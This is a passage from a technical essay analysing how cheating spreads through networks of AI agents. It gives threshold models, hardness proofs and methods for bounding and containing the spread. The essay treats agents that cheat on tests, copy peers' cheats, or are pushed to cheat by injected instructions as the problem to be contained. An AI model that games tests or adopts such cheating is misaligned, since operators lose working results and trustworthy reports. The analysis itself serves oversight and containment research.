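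Failing the test doesn't mean that the damage will be large, since perhaps only that one agent would join the seeds in cheating. A variation on the method for the largest spread can often settle this. It starts with an empty set S and keeps adding any agent that could cheat if all of its in-neighbours in S cheated along with the k strongest of its other in-neighbours, until no more agents can be added. Whichever k seeds the attacker picks, every other agent that cheats must be in S, because its support comes from at most k seeds and from earlier cheaters already in S. The total number of cheaters is therefore at most k plus the size of S.

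In the network with the lead programmer, the bound for one seed is two. The agent that trusts the lead joins S, but any other agent gets at most 1/6 from that agent and 1/6 from a seed, which is too little for it to join. For larger k the bound may be far too high, because it is computed as if the attacker could choose a different set of seeds for each agent.

The condition also shows what needs repair. To withstand two seeds, the agent that trusts the lead must have a threshold above 6/10 or give the lead a weight below 4/10. Harris and Topaz show that one can compute the smallest combination of such changes separately for each agent if the agents do not share a budget.

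Making agents less responsive is a drawback if they need to learn from one another. Harris and Topaz suppose that each agent must have a group of at most r peers with a combined weight of at least Λ, so that colleagues can direct it when necessary. The k strongest peers then have a combined weight of at least (k/r)Λ if k is smaller than r, and at least Λ otherwise. A network can meet this requirement and withstand any k seeds only if that minimum is below the lowest threshold. For example, if three reviewers must have a combined weight of 0.6, the two strongest have at least 0.4, so an agent with a threshold of 0.4 for cheating can't be safe against two seeds.

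This conflict is less severe in the model of Apt and Markakis, where an agent can have a different threshold for each behaviour. If an agent's threshold is 0.2 for accepting a correction and 0.7 for cheating, three reviewers with a combined weight of 0.6 can correct it but can't make it cheat.

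## The smallest possible spread and why it is hard to compute

Cheating spreads least when its rivals spread as far as possible first. If there is only one rival, this gives a fast, exact method for computing the smallest spread. Two rivals can block each other, and finding the best way to spread them is NP-hard. Apt and Markakis prove both results and call the problem MIN-ADOPTION.

### One rival

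Suppose that agents can only cheat or report. The method has two steps:

1. Let reporting spread alone until no other agent can report.
2. Let cheating spread among the agents that are still undecided until no other agent can cheat. Count the cheaters.

An example network has a seed for cheating, H, a seed for reporting, V, and three undecided agents, each with a threshold of 1/2. Agent 1 reads H and V, with a weight of 1/2 each. Agent 2 reads H with a weight of 2/3 and agent 1 with a weight of 1/3. Agent 3 reads agents 1 and 2, with a weight of 1/2 each.

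In step 1, agent 1 copies V and agent 3 copies agent 1. Agent 2's support for reporting is only 1/3, so it stays undecided until step 2, when it copies H. The smallest spread is two. If cheating had gone first, all three agents would have cheated, for a total of four.

Let R be the set of agents that report after step 1, and let K be the set of agents that cheat after step 2. The result is a final state, because new cheating doesn't increase any agent's support for reporting. To prove that the method is exact, we must also show that no final state has fewer cheaters.

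In any other final state F, every agent that reports belongs to R, since R contains every agent that could ever report. Suppose some member of K doesn't cheat in F, and let i be the first such member in the order in which K's members began to cheat. Agent i is not a seed, and it must read somebody, because an undecided agent without in-neighbours would have reported in step 1. The peers whose example i followed come earlier in the order, so they all cheat in F and give i enough support to cheat as well. Agent i is outside R, so it doesn't report in F either. It is therefore undecided in F even though it could cheat, which contradicts F being a final state. Every member of K must therefore cheat in every final state, so the smallest spread is the size of K.

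Each step follows every arrow at most once, so the whole calculation takes O(n²) steps, like the one for the largest spread.

### Two rivals

With two rivals, step 1 can have more than one result, because the rivals compete for the same agents. In the six-agent network, four agents cheat if reporting spreads first, but only two cheat if honest work spreads first.

Trying both orders and keeping the better result finds the smallest spread for the six agents, but not for every larger network. One counterexample has twelve agents, made up of the original six and a copy in which reporting and honest work are swapped on every menu. The X in the copy should report, because honest work would leave three agents there with no choice but to cheat. Letting honest work spread first gives two cheaters in the original and four in the copy, while letting reporting spread first gives four and two. Either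 order gives six cheaters in total. The smallest spread is four, which requires the original X to work honestly and the X in the copy to report.

An operator could deal with separate copies one at a time. In a connected network, however, a choice that protects one group of agents may expose another, and 50 agents in X's position have about 10^15 combinations of choices. Apt and Markakis say their two-step method doesn't extend to more behaviours because the order in which the rivals spread may be crucial, and there is no easy way to work it out in advance. This explains why this method fails, but they needed a hardness proof to rule out every quick method.

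### The original proof

Apt and Markakis again start from PARTITION, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The list is the same as before: 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which total 32. Each number gets an agent that reads nobody and can either report or work honestly. Two more agents, Y and Z, read all five number agents and have the same two options. Y and Z each give every number agent a weight of its number divided by 32, and each has a threshold of 1/2.

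The next two agents are P and Q. P reads Y and a seed for cheating, and it can only report or cheat. Q reads Z and another seed for cheating, and it can only work honestly or cheat. One example of cheating is enough to let either of them cheat. Agent G reads P, Q and a third seed for cheating, and its threshold is slightly above 1/2. For example, if G gives each of the three a weight of 1/3 and has a threshold of 0.6, at least two of them must cheat before G can. A chain of L agents follows G, and each reads only the agent before it.

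Suppose the agents for 6 and 10 report and the other three work honestly. Both behaviours then have a support of exactly 1/2, so Y can report while Z works honestly. P copies Y, and Q copies Z. G has one example of each behaviour, which isn't enough for any of them, so G and the chain stay undecided and only the three seeds cheat.

If the 10 is replaced with a 14, the numbers total 36, and no group of them adds up to 18. Whatever the number agents do, one behaviour has a support of at least 19/36 and the other at most 17/36, so Y and Z must adopt the same one. If both report, Q can copy only its seed, so it cheats. G then reads two cheaters and cheats too, as does the chain. If Y and Z both work honestly, P has to cheat instead, and G and the chain again cheat.

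In general, the smallest spread is three if the numbers split evenly and at least L + 5 if they don't. Apt and Markakis give exactly L + 5 for the second case, but the total can be one higher because P and Q can always copy their seeds. The proof still works because it only needs the gap between three and a very large number. Anyone who could quickly compute the smallest spread could therefore use it to solve PARTITION quickly.

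This proof has a weakness when applied to AI agents, because PARTITION is hard only if the numbers are very large. For 100 numbers below 1,000, a computer can go through the list and record every sum it can make so far. There are fewer than 100,000 possible sums, so this takes at most about ten million steps. The hard lists contain numbers with dozens of digits. The corresponding agents would have to weigh their peers to dozens of decimal places, and real agents are unlikely to respond that precisely.

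Apt and Markakis left open whether the problem is still hard when each agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads. They showed how to convert any network into one with equal weights. For each agent and each behaviour, the conversion adds an intermediary for every minimal group of peers that could make the agent adopt the behaviour. The intermediary adopts the behaviour once the whole group has, and the agent can then copy the intermediary. But an agent can have so many of these groups that the conversion is too slow to use in a hardness proof. In the worst case, it turns 20 agents with three behaviours into about 63 million agents.

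### A proof with equal weights

Starting from a different problem, 3-SAT, avoids the conversion. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT the prototypical NP-complete problem.

Suppose a town planning a park must decide whether to include each of several features, such as a pond, a playground and a café. Each resident has three wishes, for example a pond, a playground and no café, and is content if at least one comes true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some plan makes every resident content. Textbooks call the yes-or-no decisions *variables* and the residents *clauses*.

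The proof turns any such list of wishes into a network with three behaviours: reporting (r), honest work (w) and cheating (h). Reporting stands for the answer "yes" and honest work for "no".

| Agents | Menu | Whose work they read |
|---|---|---|
| S | h | nobody's (a seed for cheating) |
| Question agents, one per question | r, w | nobody's |
| Yes-agents, one per question | r, h | the question agent |
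| No-agents, one per question | w, h | the question agent |
| Resident agents, one per resident | r, w, h | S and the agents for the resident's three wishes |
| Filter agents, one per resident | w, h | the resident agent |
| G | r, h | all the filter agents |
| A chain of L agents | r, h | G for the first, the previous agent for the others |

Every agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads, and one example is always enough for it to adopt a behaviour. For instance, a resident agent gives each of its four in-neighbours a weight of 1/4 and has a threshold of 1/4 for every behaviour.

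A question agent can act at any time, so it has chosen an answer in every final state. If the town builds a pond, the pond's question agent reports and its yes-agent can copy it. The no-agent can't report, so it stays undecided. If the town doesn't build a pond, the no-agent works honestly and the yes-agent stays undecided. Neither the yes-agent nor the no-agent can cheat, because they read only the question agent, which never cheats.

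A resident agent can always cheat by copying S, but it can report or work honestly only if at least one of the resident's wishes has come true.

Only cheating can pass from a resident agent to the chain, because the filter agents can't report and G can't work honestly. If G read the resident agents directly, one content resident agent might give G an example of reporting. G could then report, and the chain would be safe even if another resident agent cheated.

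If some plan makes everyone content, the question agents can choose that plan, and each resident agent can copy one of the wishes that came true. Then no resident agent cheats, so no filter agent can cheat either, and G and the chain stay undecided. S is the only cheater, so the smallest spread is 1.

Suppose instead that no plan makes everyone content. Then whatever the question agents choose, at least one resident gets none of their three wishes. The agents for those wishes are undecided, so the resident agent has only S to copy and must cheat. Its filter agent has no other example and cheats too. G can't report, because no filter agent ever does, so it must cheat, and so must every agent in the chain. The cheaters include S, the resident agent, the filter agent, G and all L agents in the chain, so the smallest spread is at least L + 4.

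With 10 questions, 30 residents and a chain of 908 agents, the network has exactly 1,000 agents:

10 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 1 + 1 + 908 = 1,000.

The smallest spread is 1 if some plan makes everyone content, and at least 912 otherwise. The largest spread is 970 in either case, because everyone except the question agents, the yes-agents and the no-agents can cheat. Calculating the largest spread is quick, but it doesn't help determine whether the smallest is 1 or at least 912.

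A tiny change to the network can turn one answer into the other. Suppose there are only three questions, so the town has eight possible plans. A resident with a wish about each question is discontent only under the plan that denies all three wishes. For example, a resident who wants a pond, a playground and no café is discontent only if the town builds a café and nothing else. Seven residents with different lists of wishes rule out seven plans and leave one that suits them all. Their network, including a chain of 975 agents, has 1,000 agents and a smallest spread of 1. An eighth resident who objects to the last plan adds only two agents but raises the smallest spread to 979.

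### Which features matter

The network in this proof has no loops, so no agent's choice can come back to influence that agent. The weights are equal, and each agent's threshold is the same for every behaviour. Every agent needs only one example to adopt a behaviour. This makes the worst case easier to approximate when an attacker chooses the seeds, but it doesn't help here.

G is the only agent that may have to read many others, and a row of agents can replace it. Each agent in the row has the same menu as G and reads one filter agent and the previous agent in the row. The chain follows the last agent in the row. If any resident agent cheats, the cheating enters the row through that resident's filter agent and travels to the end. No agent in the new network reads more than four others, compared with six in Vaid's networks.

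Teams of agents often consist of copies of one model with the same menu. The problem is still hard for identical menus as long as agents can differ in how readily they adopt each behaviour, because thresholds can replace the differences between menus. If we halve all the weights and thresholds, the agents that each agent reads have a total weight of 1/2, so no agent can reach a threshold of 1. We can then give every agent except S all three behaviours and set a threshold of 1 for those it should never adopt. Thresholds don't restrict agents that read nobody, so a question agent could now cheat, but this would only add a cheater and make neither answer's wish come true.

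The third behaviour is essential to the difficulty. If reporting and honest work counted as the same behaviour, the two-step method would find the smallest spread at once.

### How inaccurate an estimate has to be

Even a rough estimate of the smallest spread, which may be all an operator needs, is hard to guarantee, as the same networks show. Suppose a quick method always returned a number between the true smallest spread and 900 times that number. For the network with 10 questions and 30 residents, it would return at most 900 if a suitable plan existed and at least 912 if none did, so its result would solve the 3-SAT problem. A method that was never wrong by more than 455 agents in a network of this size would also solve it, since it would return at most 456 in the first case and at least 457 in the second.

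The theorem covers networks of any size, not just the 1,000-agent example. The chain can grow with the list of wishes, but its length must stay polynomial so that the network can still be built quickly.

Apt and Markakis state the limit as a ratio of Ω(n), meaning at least some fixed fraction of n once n is large. In their proof, the smallest spread is either three or at least L + 5, where L is the length of the chain. The chain can make up nearly the whole network, so no quick method can guarantee a ratio much below n/3 unless P equals NP.

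The proof from 3-SAT raises this limit to almost n. Let k be the number of agents outside the chain, and give the chain k² agents. The network then has n = k² + k agents, and its smallest spread is either 1 or more than n − √n. With 100 agents outside the chain, the network has 10,100 agents, and its smallest spread is either 1 or at least 10,004.

These ratios rule out almost any useful guarantee. If a network has at least one seed for cheating, every final state has between 1 and n cheaters. Letting the agents adopt behaviours in an arbitrary order and counting the cheaters at the end therefore gives at most n times the smallest spread. On the hardest networks, no quick method can guarantee a much better ratio.

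A useful lower bound on the smallest possible spread is no easier to compute. An operator who wants to show that rescheduling is futile needs a number that the spread can't fall below. If there is a seed, 1 is always a valid lower bound, but it is useless. A quick method that always returned a valid lower bound, and never one hundreds of times too low, would again separate the two cases.

### What the theorem does and does not rule out

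The theorem is about the worst case, so particular networks may be easy. A computer can easily handle even the 1,000-agent network, because ten questions have only 1,024 possible plans. With 100 questions there are about 10^30 plans, too many to try them all, although a better search method might still work for a particular list of wishes.

The theorem also covers only methods that guarantee their accuracy. A method without a guarantee may often be right. If someone finds an order of events that ends with one cheater, anyone can easily replay it and check that each adoption obeys the rule, which confirms that the smallest spread is at most one cheater.

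Failing to find such an order is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose that only one of the 1,024 plans makes all 30 residents content. If the ten question agents choose at random, they choose that plan about once in a thousand runs. All 30 resident agents must also follow a wish that came true instead of copying S. If each did so half the time, this would happen about once in a billion runs with the right plan. In all other runs, at least one resident agent cheats, and the total number of cheaters is at least 912. Someone who simulated the team a million times would almost certainly see at least 912 cheaters every time, and might wrongly conclude that the number can't go lower.

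For an operator who controls neither the choices nor the timing, the simulation is a better guide to what will happen than a final state that occurs once in a trillion runs. The smallest spread matters to someone who can steer the agents, or who has to decide whether steering could ever be enough. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can reliably determine, for every network, whether steering could be enough.

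### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem, but the best method might still take less than exponential time and be much faster than trying every possibility. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger assumption. Under this hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cq) steps in the worst case, where q is the number of questions.

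Fortnow explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because it implied many other hardness results. One concerned Clique, the problem of finding a large group of people who are all linked to each other. If the hypothesis is true, the time needed to solve Clique grows exponentially with the number of people.

The same reasoning would have applied to the smallest spread. If the chain in the proof from 3-SAT is short, the number of agents grows in proportion to the number of questions and residents, and another known result lets one assume that the residents don't greatly outnumber the questions. Computing the smallest spread exactly would therefore also have needed exponential time.

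In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. By Fortnow's account, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with q questions and m residents in time

(q + m)^O(1) · 2^O(q log log q / √(log q)).

The exponent eventually falls below cq for every positive c, which the hypothesis had ruled out. The algorithm also counts the solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal research model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies produced versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

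The hardness theorem for the smallest spread still holds, because it assumes only that P and NP differ. The refutation does remove the reason for presuming that an exact calculation must take exponential time. It doesn't supply a fast method for arbitrary networks of agents, but it makes it more plausible that somebody will find a method much faster than exhaustive search on very large networks.

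P versus NP was still open on 4 November 2026, when Fortnow published *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Another post on the blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reproduces an older note that gives two reasons why researchers believe P and NP differ. The first is that many people have looked for a quick method for an NP-complete problem without success, and the second is that such a method would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. According to the note, the second reason is more compelling, though neither is a proof. The first is arguably weaker now, since a long record of failed attempts also seemed to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

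The new algorithms make no practical difference for networks of any realistic size. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the exponent in OpenAI's running time is q times the factor log log q / √(log q). With logarithms to base 2, this factor is 1 at 65,536 questions, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every plan. The factor is still about 0.66 at 2^100 questions and falls to about 0.13 at 2^10,000.

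In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) used the algorithm's settings to calculate the input size at which it stops being an exhaustive search. Even the faster of its two versions tries every possibility unless the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131,071, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

Practical 3-SAT solvers use a different technique, conflict-driven clause learning, which records why each attempt failed so that the search doesn't repeat the mistake. They are often fast, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast on every input. Fortnow expects the new algorithm will never beat them.

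## What "guaranteed containment" can mean, and which versions are easy to check

Some guarantees of containment are easy to check and others are hard, because the largest spread of cheating is easy to compute and the smallest is not. For instance, an operator who wants to be sure that no more than 50 agents will ever cheat needs to know only the largest spread, which can be computed exactly and quickly.

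Apt and Markakis classified several such questions as easy or hard. A question is "easy" if some polynomial-time method answers it for every network. The table below restates the questions for AI agents and answers each for the six-agent network, which has one seed for cheating, H, and five final states, each with between two and five cheaters.

| Statement | Two behaviours | Three or more | In the six-agent network |
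|---|---|---|---|
| At most k agents ever cheat, whatever the order | easy | easy | true for k = 5, false for k = 4 |
| This agent can never cheat | easy | easy | true only of X |
| This agent can settle on some behaviour | easy | easy | true of every agent |
| Every agent must end up working honestly | easy | easy | false, since H cheats |
| Only one final state is possible | easy | easy | false, since there are five |
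| This agent must end up working honestly | easy | co-NP-complete | false of every agent |
| At least k agents end up working honestly, whatever the order | easy | co-NP-complete | true only for k = 0 |
| Some order holds cheating to k agents | easy | NP-complete | true for k = 2, false for k = 1 |
| This agent must settle on some behaviour | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | true of every agent |

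Running the method for the largest spread once for each behaviour on an agent's menu shows whether the agent can settle on anything.

A small change in wording can change where a guarantee falls in the table. "At least one of the six agents will not cheat" is easy to confirm, because at most five ever do. "At least one of the six agents will work honestly" is false, because nobody works honestly if X reports the fault. The first guarantee is enough for an operator who only wants to limit the damage. An operator who also needs the work done has to know the smallest spread of honest work, which is hard to compute when there are two other behaviours.

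The statement that some order limits cheating to k agents is weaker than the others. It means only that a good outcome is possible, so it is useful mainly to someone who can steer the agents towards that outcome.

### Everyone, or one agent in particular

Apt and Markakis proved that every agent must end up with the same behaviour, say honest work, exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Every agent that reads nobody has honest work as its only option.
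2. Honest work is on every agent's menu.
3. Honest work reaches every agent if it spreads alone.

The first two conditions ensure that no other behaviour ever gets a first adopter. A seed for cheating would violate the second condition, since a seed has only one behaviour on its menu. Without competing behaviours, honest work can spread in only one way, and we can use the method for the largest spread to check whether it reaches everyone.

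To meet these conditions in the six-agent network, the operator would have to make H honest, take reporting off X's menu and add honest work to A's. Cheating could stay on the menus of A, B, C and D, because no other agent would set an example of cheating. But one injected instruction that made any agent cheat would void the guarantee, even if the cheating spread no further, because that agent would not be working honestly.

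A more useful question is whether every agent *other than the seeds* must end up working honestly. This is also easy to check. We first confirm that no rival's seeds can win over any other agent and that no agent without in-neighbours can choose a rival. Then we check that honest work reaches everyone else. The six-agent network fails because H alone can make A or B cheat.

The condition that Harris and Topaz found can rule out any spread from up to k harmful seeds when the operator doesn't know where they are. Their full model also includes a standing pressure on each member of an institution from its rules, norms and hierarchy. If an agent acts once the total pressure reaches 0.6 and the standing pressure is 0.2, its peers need to supply only 0.4. An operator who told coding agents to pass the tests by any means might therefore make a safe network unsafe without changing any links. Harris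 and Topaz assume that the standing pressure is never enough by itself to make an agent act. That assumption fails for a few of Vaid's agents, which cheated even when working alone.

A promise about one agent can be harder to check than the same promise about everyone. A promise that everyone will work honestly rules out competition, but a promise about D alone lets the other agents compete in many ways before D chooses.

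With two behaviours, the two-step method for the smallest spread is enough to check whether D must work honestly, because if D works honestly even when cheating spreads first, it does so in every final state. With three behaviours, there may be no single ordering that is worst for D. To prove that the check is then hard, Apt and Markakis reuse their network for the smallest spread without its long chain. In that network, agent G must cheat exactly when the list of numbers has no even split. The proof doesn't depend on which behaviour is called cheating, so confirming that an agent must work honestly is equally hard.

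### Agents that may never decide

Checking that an agent must settle on some behaviour, no matter which, is hard even when there are only two behaviours and both are harmless. Suppose a release agent publishes a team's code only if two reviewers, Y and Z, both approve it, and withdraws it only if both object. The reviewers read five other agents, each free to approve or object, and have the same weights and thresholds as Y and Z in the original hardness proof for the smallest spread.

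As in that proof, Y and Z can disagree exactly when the numbers have an even split. If they disagree, the release agent waits forever, so confirming that it must act is as hard as confirming that a list of numbers has no even split.

This is consistent with the quick method for two behaviours, which lets the objections spread first to check whether the release agent can avoid approving. Checking whether the agent can avoid deciding at all requires keeping approvals and objections in balance, and letting either spread first may destroy that balance.

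Most of the table follows from the difference between what *can* happen and what *must* happen. Finding out what a single behaviour can reach is easy, because rivals can only hinder it and we can assume that they don't. Finding out what must happen while several behaviours compete is usually hard. The exceptions are questions whose answer is "no" as soon as there is any real competition, such as whether only one final state is possible.

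### Choosing which agents to protect

So far the operator has only been checking a team, but they may also be able to lock certain agents into harmless behaviour before the cheating spreads. The largest spread after any particular intervention is easy to compute, so the difficulty is choosing among interventions.

In the six-agent network, the largest spread is five. Locking in X doesn't reduce it, locking in A, B or D reduces it to four, and locking in C reduces it to three. A greedy operator who can lock in two agents would therefore start with C and then add A or B, leaving two cheaters. Locking in A and B would be better, because then only H could cheat.

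The greedy choice fails here because protection does not have diminishing returns. Protecting A or B alone saves one agent, but protecting both saves four.

With six agents, one can try every pair. In general there is probably no fast method, even if only one behaviour is spreading. *Local treewidth of random and noisy graphs with applications to stopping contagion* (2022) considers networks in which everyone needs two infected neighbours to become infected. Given the people who are already infected and a group to protect, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing at most ℓ people can keep the infection from the rest of the group.

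If the thresholds are random, a planner can at least guarantee a good result on average. Xinran He and colleagues study a planner who knows where a rumour started and picks k people to start a correction. Everyone has two random thresholds between 0 and 1, one for the rumour and one for the correction. Finding the best k people is NP-hard, but the greedy method achieves at least about 63% of the largest possible reduction in the expected number of people who believe the rumour.

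That percentage refers to the people saved, not to those who still believe the rumour. Suppose the rumour would otherwise reach 120 people on average, and the best choice of k would reduce this to 20, saving 100. The greedy method is guaranteed to save at least 63, so it may leave 57 believers, almost three times as many as the best choice. These numbers are averages over the random thresholds, so they do not limit how far the rumour spreads in a particular team.

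He and colleagues also simulated a rumour on a network of about 15,000 physicists linked by joint papers, and found that correcting it took a lot of resources. The rumour started with the best-connected people. The planner used a faster method that had matched the greedy method in smaller tests.

| People who start the rumour | Believers without a correction | People who start the correction | Believers with it |
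|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 23 | 7 |
| 10 | 213 | 199 | 21 |
| 50 | 964 | 926 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 5,836 | 1,000 | 4,846 |

Countering the rumour took about 20 people for each person who started it. When 1,000 people countered a rumour started by 1,000, the number of believers fell by only 17%. Starting the correction with the best-connected people did almost nothing, but starting it with direct contacts of those who started the rumour worked fairly well. An operator who can't tell which agents have been compromised may therefore get little benefit from adding honest ones.

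### More than one correction

The guarantee for the greedy method can fail if several corrections circulate at once. *On Misinformation Containment in Online Social Networks* (Tong, Wu and Du, 2018) analyses a model without thresholds. A person who takes up a message gets one chance to pass it on to each contact, with a fixed probability of success. People keep the first message that reaches them, and if several arrive at the same moment, each person follows a personal ranking of the messages.

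In this model, adding a correction can increase the harm. Suppose a team's lead has posted a warning against a cheat, and the operator adds a second warning from a monitoring tool. Agent Y receives both warnings at once, prefers the tool's warning and passes that one on to agent Z. An example of the cheat reaches Z at the same moment. Z trusts the lead more than the cheater, but the cheater more than the tool, so it cheats. Without the second warning, Y would have passed on the lead's warning and Z would have followed it.

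Tong and colleagues use pairs like Y and Z to prove that no polynomial-time method can get the number of misinformed people within a certain factor of the minimum. This factor grows faster than any fixed power of log m, where m is the number of people who could start the new correction. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems can't be solved in time n^polylog(n), which is slightly more than polynomial. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are far slower than that, so they don't contradict the assumption.

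The greedy guarantee holds again if everybody ranks the messages the same way, or if the misinformation either wins every tie against a correction or loses every one. For other rankings, Tong and colleagues run the greedy method three times and keep the best result: once with the true rankings, once with the corrections winning every tie, and once with the misinformation winning every tie. In a simulation on a Twitter network of 10,000 users, 20 people chosen this way reduced the number of misinformed users from 180 to 100, while simpler methods barely got it below 160.

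The method worked well there, but its guarantee would have been no help. The number of users guaranteed not to be misinformed is at most about 63% of the largest number possible. Even if the best choice could have protected all 10,000 users, the guarantee would have covered only about 6,300, fewer than the 9,820 who were not misinformed when nothing was done.

### Controlling the order

An operator who can't change any agent may still be able to decide when each one acts. Bredereck and Elkind (2017), in *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks*, point out that a social network can do this by delaying the posts it shows to its users. Their model has two opinions and links that run in both directions. People adopt the other opinion if a strict majority of their neighbours holds it, and they can switch back later.

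With two behaviours, the smallest spread can be easy to find even if choices aren't permanent. Suppose the two opinions are cheating and honest work. The order of switching that produces the least cheating has two phases. First, cheaters with an honest majority around them switch to honest work until no such cheater is left. Then honest agents with a cheating majority around them switch to cheating until no more can. Swapping the phases produces the most cheating. No agent switches more than twice in either order, and both orders are quick to compute.

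Bredereck and Elkind proved that deciding whether any order of updates can lead to a given final state is NP-complete, although it takes linear time if no agent has more than two neighbours. The question is easy when choices are permanent, as in the model of Apt and Markakis. One can then let each agent adopt its intended behaviour as soon as it has enough support, since this never takes support away from any other agent.

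In Bredereck and Elkind's model, an operator needs to control only when agents act, because a strict majority leaves an agent only one way to switch. But the six agents often have a choice. If the operator decides when they act but not what they do, no schedule can guarantee fewer than five cheaters. A and B can copy H whenever their turn comes, and C and D then have nobody else to copy.

A third behaviour can make even the largest spread hard to compute if agents weigh behaviours against each other. *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion when Tertium Datur Est* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2019) studies people who follow the most common opinion among their neighbours. If three of an agent's neighbours cheat and four report, the agent reports too. If two of the four then switch to honest work, cheating becomes the most common behaviour, and the agent may cheat even though no new cheater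 has appeared.

A rival can thus help cheating to spread, which is impossible in the model of Apt and Markakis. Finding the worst case now requires working out which rivals should spread and when. Auletta and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order spreads an opinion to at least k people, even if nobody changes opinion more than once. In one of their examples, always spreading the chosen opinion first leaves it with three supporters, while a better order spreads it to everyone, however large the network is.

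Requiring a strict majority doesn't remove the difficulty if agents can abandon a behaviour. Bredereck, Jacobs and Kellerhals (2020), in *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion in Few Steps*, found that with three opinions the largest spread is hard to compute or even approximate, even if nobody has more than three neighbours. A cheater with three neighbours stops cheating if two of them agree on another behaviour. If one of those two instead reports and the other works honestly, it keeps cheating. The worst order therefore keeps the well-behaved agents split between reporting and working honestly.

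In both models, the method for finding the largest spread still gives an upper bound, though not always an exact one. Under a strict majority rule, an agent with three neighbours starts cheating only if at least two of them cheat, so the method can use a threshold of 2/3. If an agent with seven neighbours copies the most common of three behaviours, at least three neighbours must share that behaviour, so a threshold of 3/7 is low enough. The resulting set contains every agent that could ever cheat, including those that later stop.

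## Cases in which the smallest spread can be computed or estimated

The smallest spread is hard to compute because agents can choose between rivals. This difficulty disappears in networks where no agent ever has such a choice, or where the choice doesn't affect the cheating. In other networks, an operator can still compute a rough lower bound, or rerun the team many times to see what usually happens.

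### Networks with one final state

If a network has only one final state, its largest and smallest spread are equal, and the quick method for the largest spread gives both. Apt and Markakis found a test for this. The test proceeds in rounds, and in each round every agent that can adopt a behaviour does so at the same moment. Along the way it looks for two warning signs:

- an undecided agent can adopt more than one behaviour;
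- an agent that has adopted one behaviour now has enough support for another one from its original menu.

The network has more than one final state if either sign appears, and only one if neither has appeared by the time no agent can move.

The second sign is easy to overlook. Suppose agent D reads only a seed for cheating, while agent C reads D and a seed for honest work, giving each a weight of 1/2. Both agents can cheat or work honestly, and all thresholds are 1/2. In the first round, D cheats, and C works honestly because D has not yet set an example. Neither had a choice, but C could have cheated if it had waited for D. The test detects this because C has enough support for cheating at the end of the round.

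An agent that shows the second sign could have ended up with the other behaviour. The agents that now support that behaviour copied it from one another or from seeds, so none of them depended on what this agent did. It could have waited for them and then copied them.

Conversely, suppose neither sign appears, but in some other sequence of events an agent adopts a behaviour that it doesn't have at the end of the test. Take the first such adoption. The peers it follows also have that behaviour at the end of the test, so the agent has enough support for it there too. If the agent is undecided at the end of the test, the test stopped too early. If it has adopted a different behaviour, it shows the second sign. Both are impossible, so other sequences can only repeat the test's adoptions in a different order. They must also make all of them, because support never goes away.

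The test takes O(n² + n|P|) steps for n agents and |P| behaviours. The n² term comes from following each arrow at most once, and the n|P| term comes from setting up a counter for each agent and each behaviour on its menu. For a network of 256 agents with six in-neighbours each and three behaviours, the test needs 768 counters and at most 1,536 additions.

The six-agent network fails the test immediately because X reads nobody and has two behaviours on its menu. It still fails if X's choice is fixed in advance. If X works honestly, B can copy either X or H, and if X reports, A can copy either of them. But failing the test doesn't prove that the largest and smallest spread of cheating differ, since the final states may differ only in who reports and who works honestly.

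Apt and Markakis also derived a shortcut for the case where every threshold is above 1/2. The final state is then unique exactly when each agent that reads nobody has a single behaviour on its menu. This is because the weights into an agent add up to at most 1, so two behaviours can't both have support above 1/2. An agent that reads only one other agent may have a lower threshold, because that one agent can't support two behaviours. The same argument works whenever any two of an agent's thresholds add up to more than 1, such as 0.7 for cheating and 0.4 for reporting.

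High thresholds make the outcome predictable partly by preventing agents from influencing one another. Suppose all thresholds in the six-agent network are 0.6 and X's choice is fixed. A and B each read two agents that disagree, so neither adopts a behaviour, and C and D have no behaviour to copy. H is the only cheater, but four of the six agents never settle on a behaviour. High thresholds may also be rare in practice. An agent with six equally weighted in-neighbours would need four examples, but a single accepted cheat was usually enough in Vaid's teams.

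### Rivals that can replace each other

The two-step method for one rival also gives the exact smallest spread for several rivals if it doesn't matter which one an agent adopts. It doesn't matter when all undecided agents have the same menu and every behaviour on it spreads by single-contact adoption. An agent can then copy any rival on the menu as soon as one peer has adopted it, and whoever reads that agent can copy it in turn. The operator can therefore treat reporting and honest work as a single behaviour, "not cheating", when applying the method.

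Neither single-contact adoption nor equal menus is enough alone. The network in the proof from 3-SAT uses single-contact adoption throughout, but its menus differ, so a filter agent can't copy a resident agent that reports. Equal menus don't help an agent that needs two examples of a behaviour if it reads one agent that reports and one that works honestly, because it then has only one example of each.

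### A known order and known choices

Only one sequence of events is possible if the operator knows when each agent acts and which behaviour it chooses whenever several are open to it. A single simulation then gives the smallest spread after at most n adoptions.

Some teams run on a fixed schedule, with one agent called after another, but the schedule alone does not make the smallest spread easy to compute. In the network from the 3-SAT proof, the smallest spread would be just as hard to compute if the question agents always acted first and the chain last, because the question agents could still give either answer.

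### A lower bound for every network

It would overstate the hardness theorem to conclude that nobody can quickly compute a lower bound on the smallest spread. The following method gives a valid one for any network:

1. For each rival, run the method for the largest spread to find all the agents that the rival could reach. Set these agents aside.
2. Start with the seeds for cheating, and let cheating spread among the remaining agents alone. Count the cheaters.

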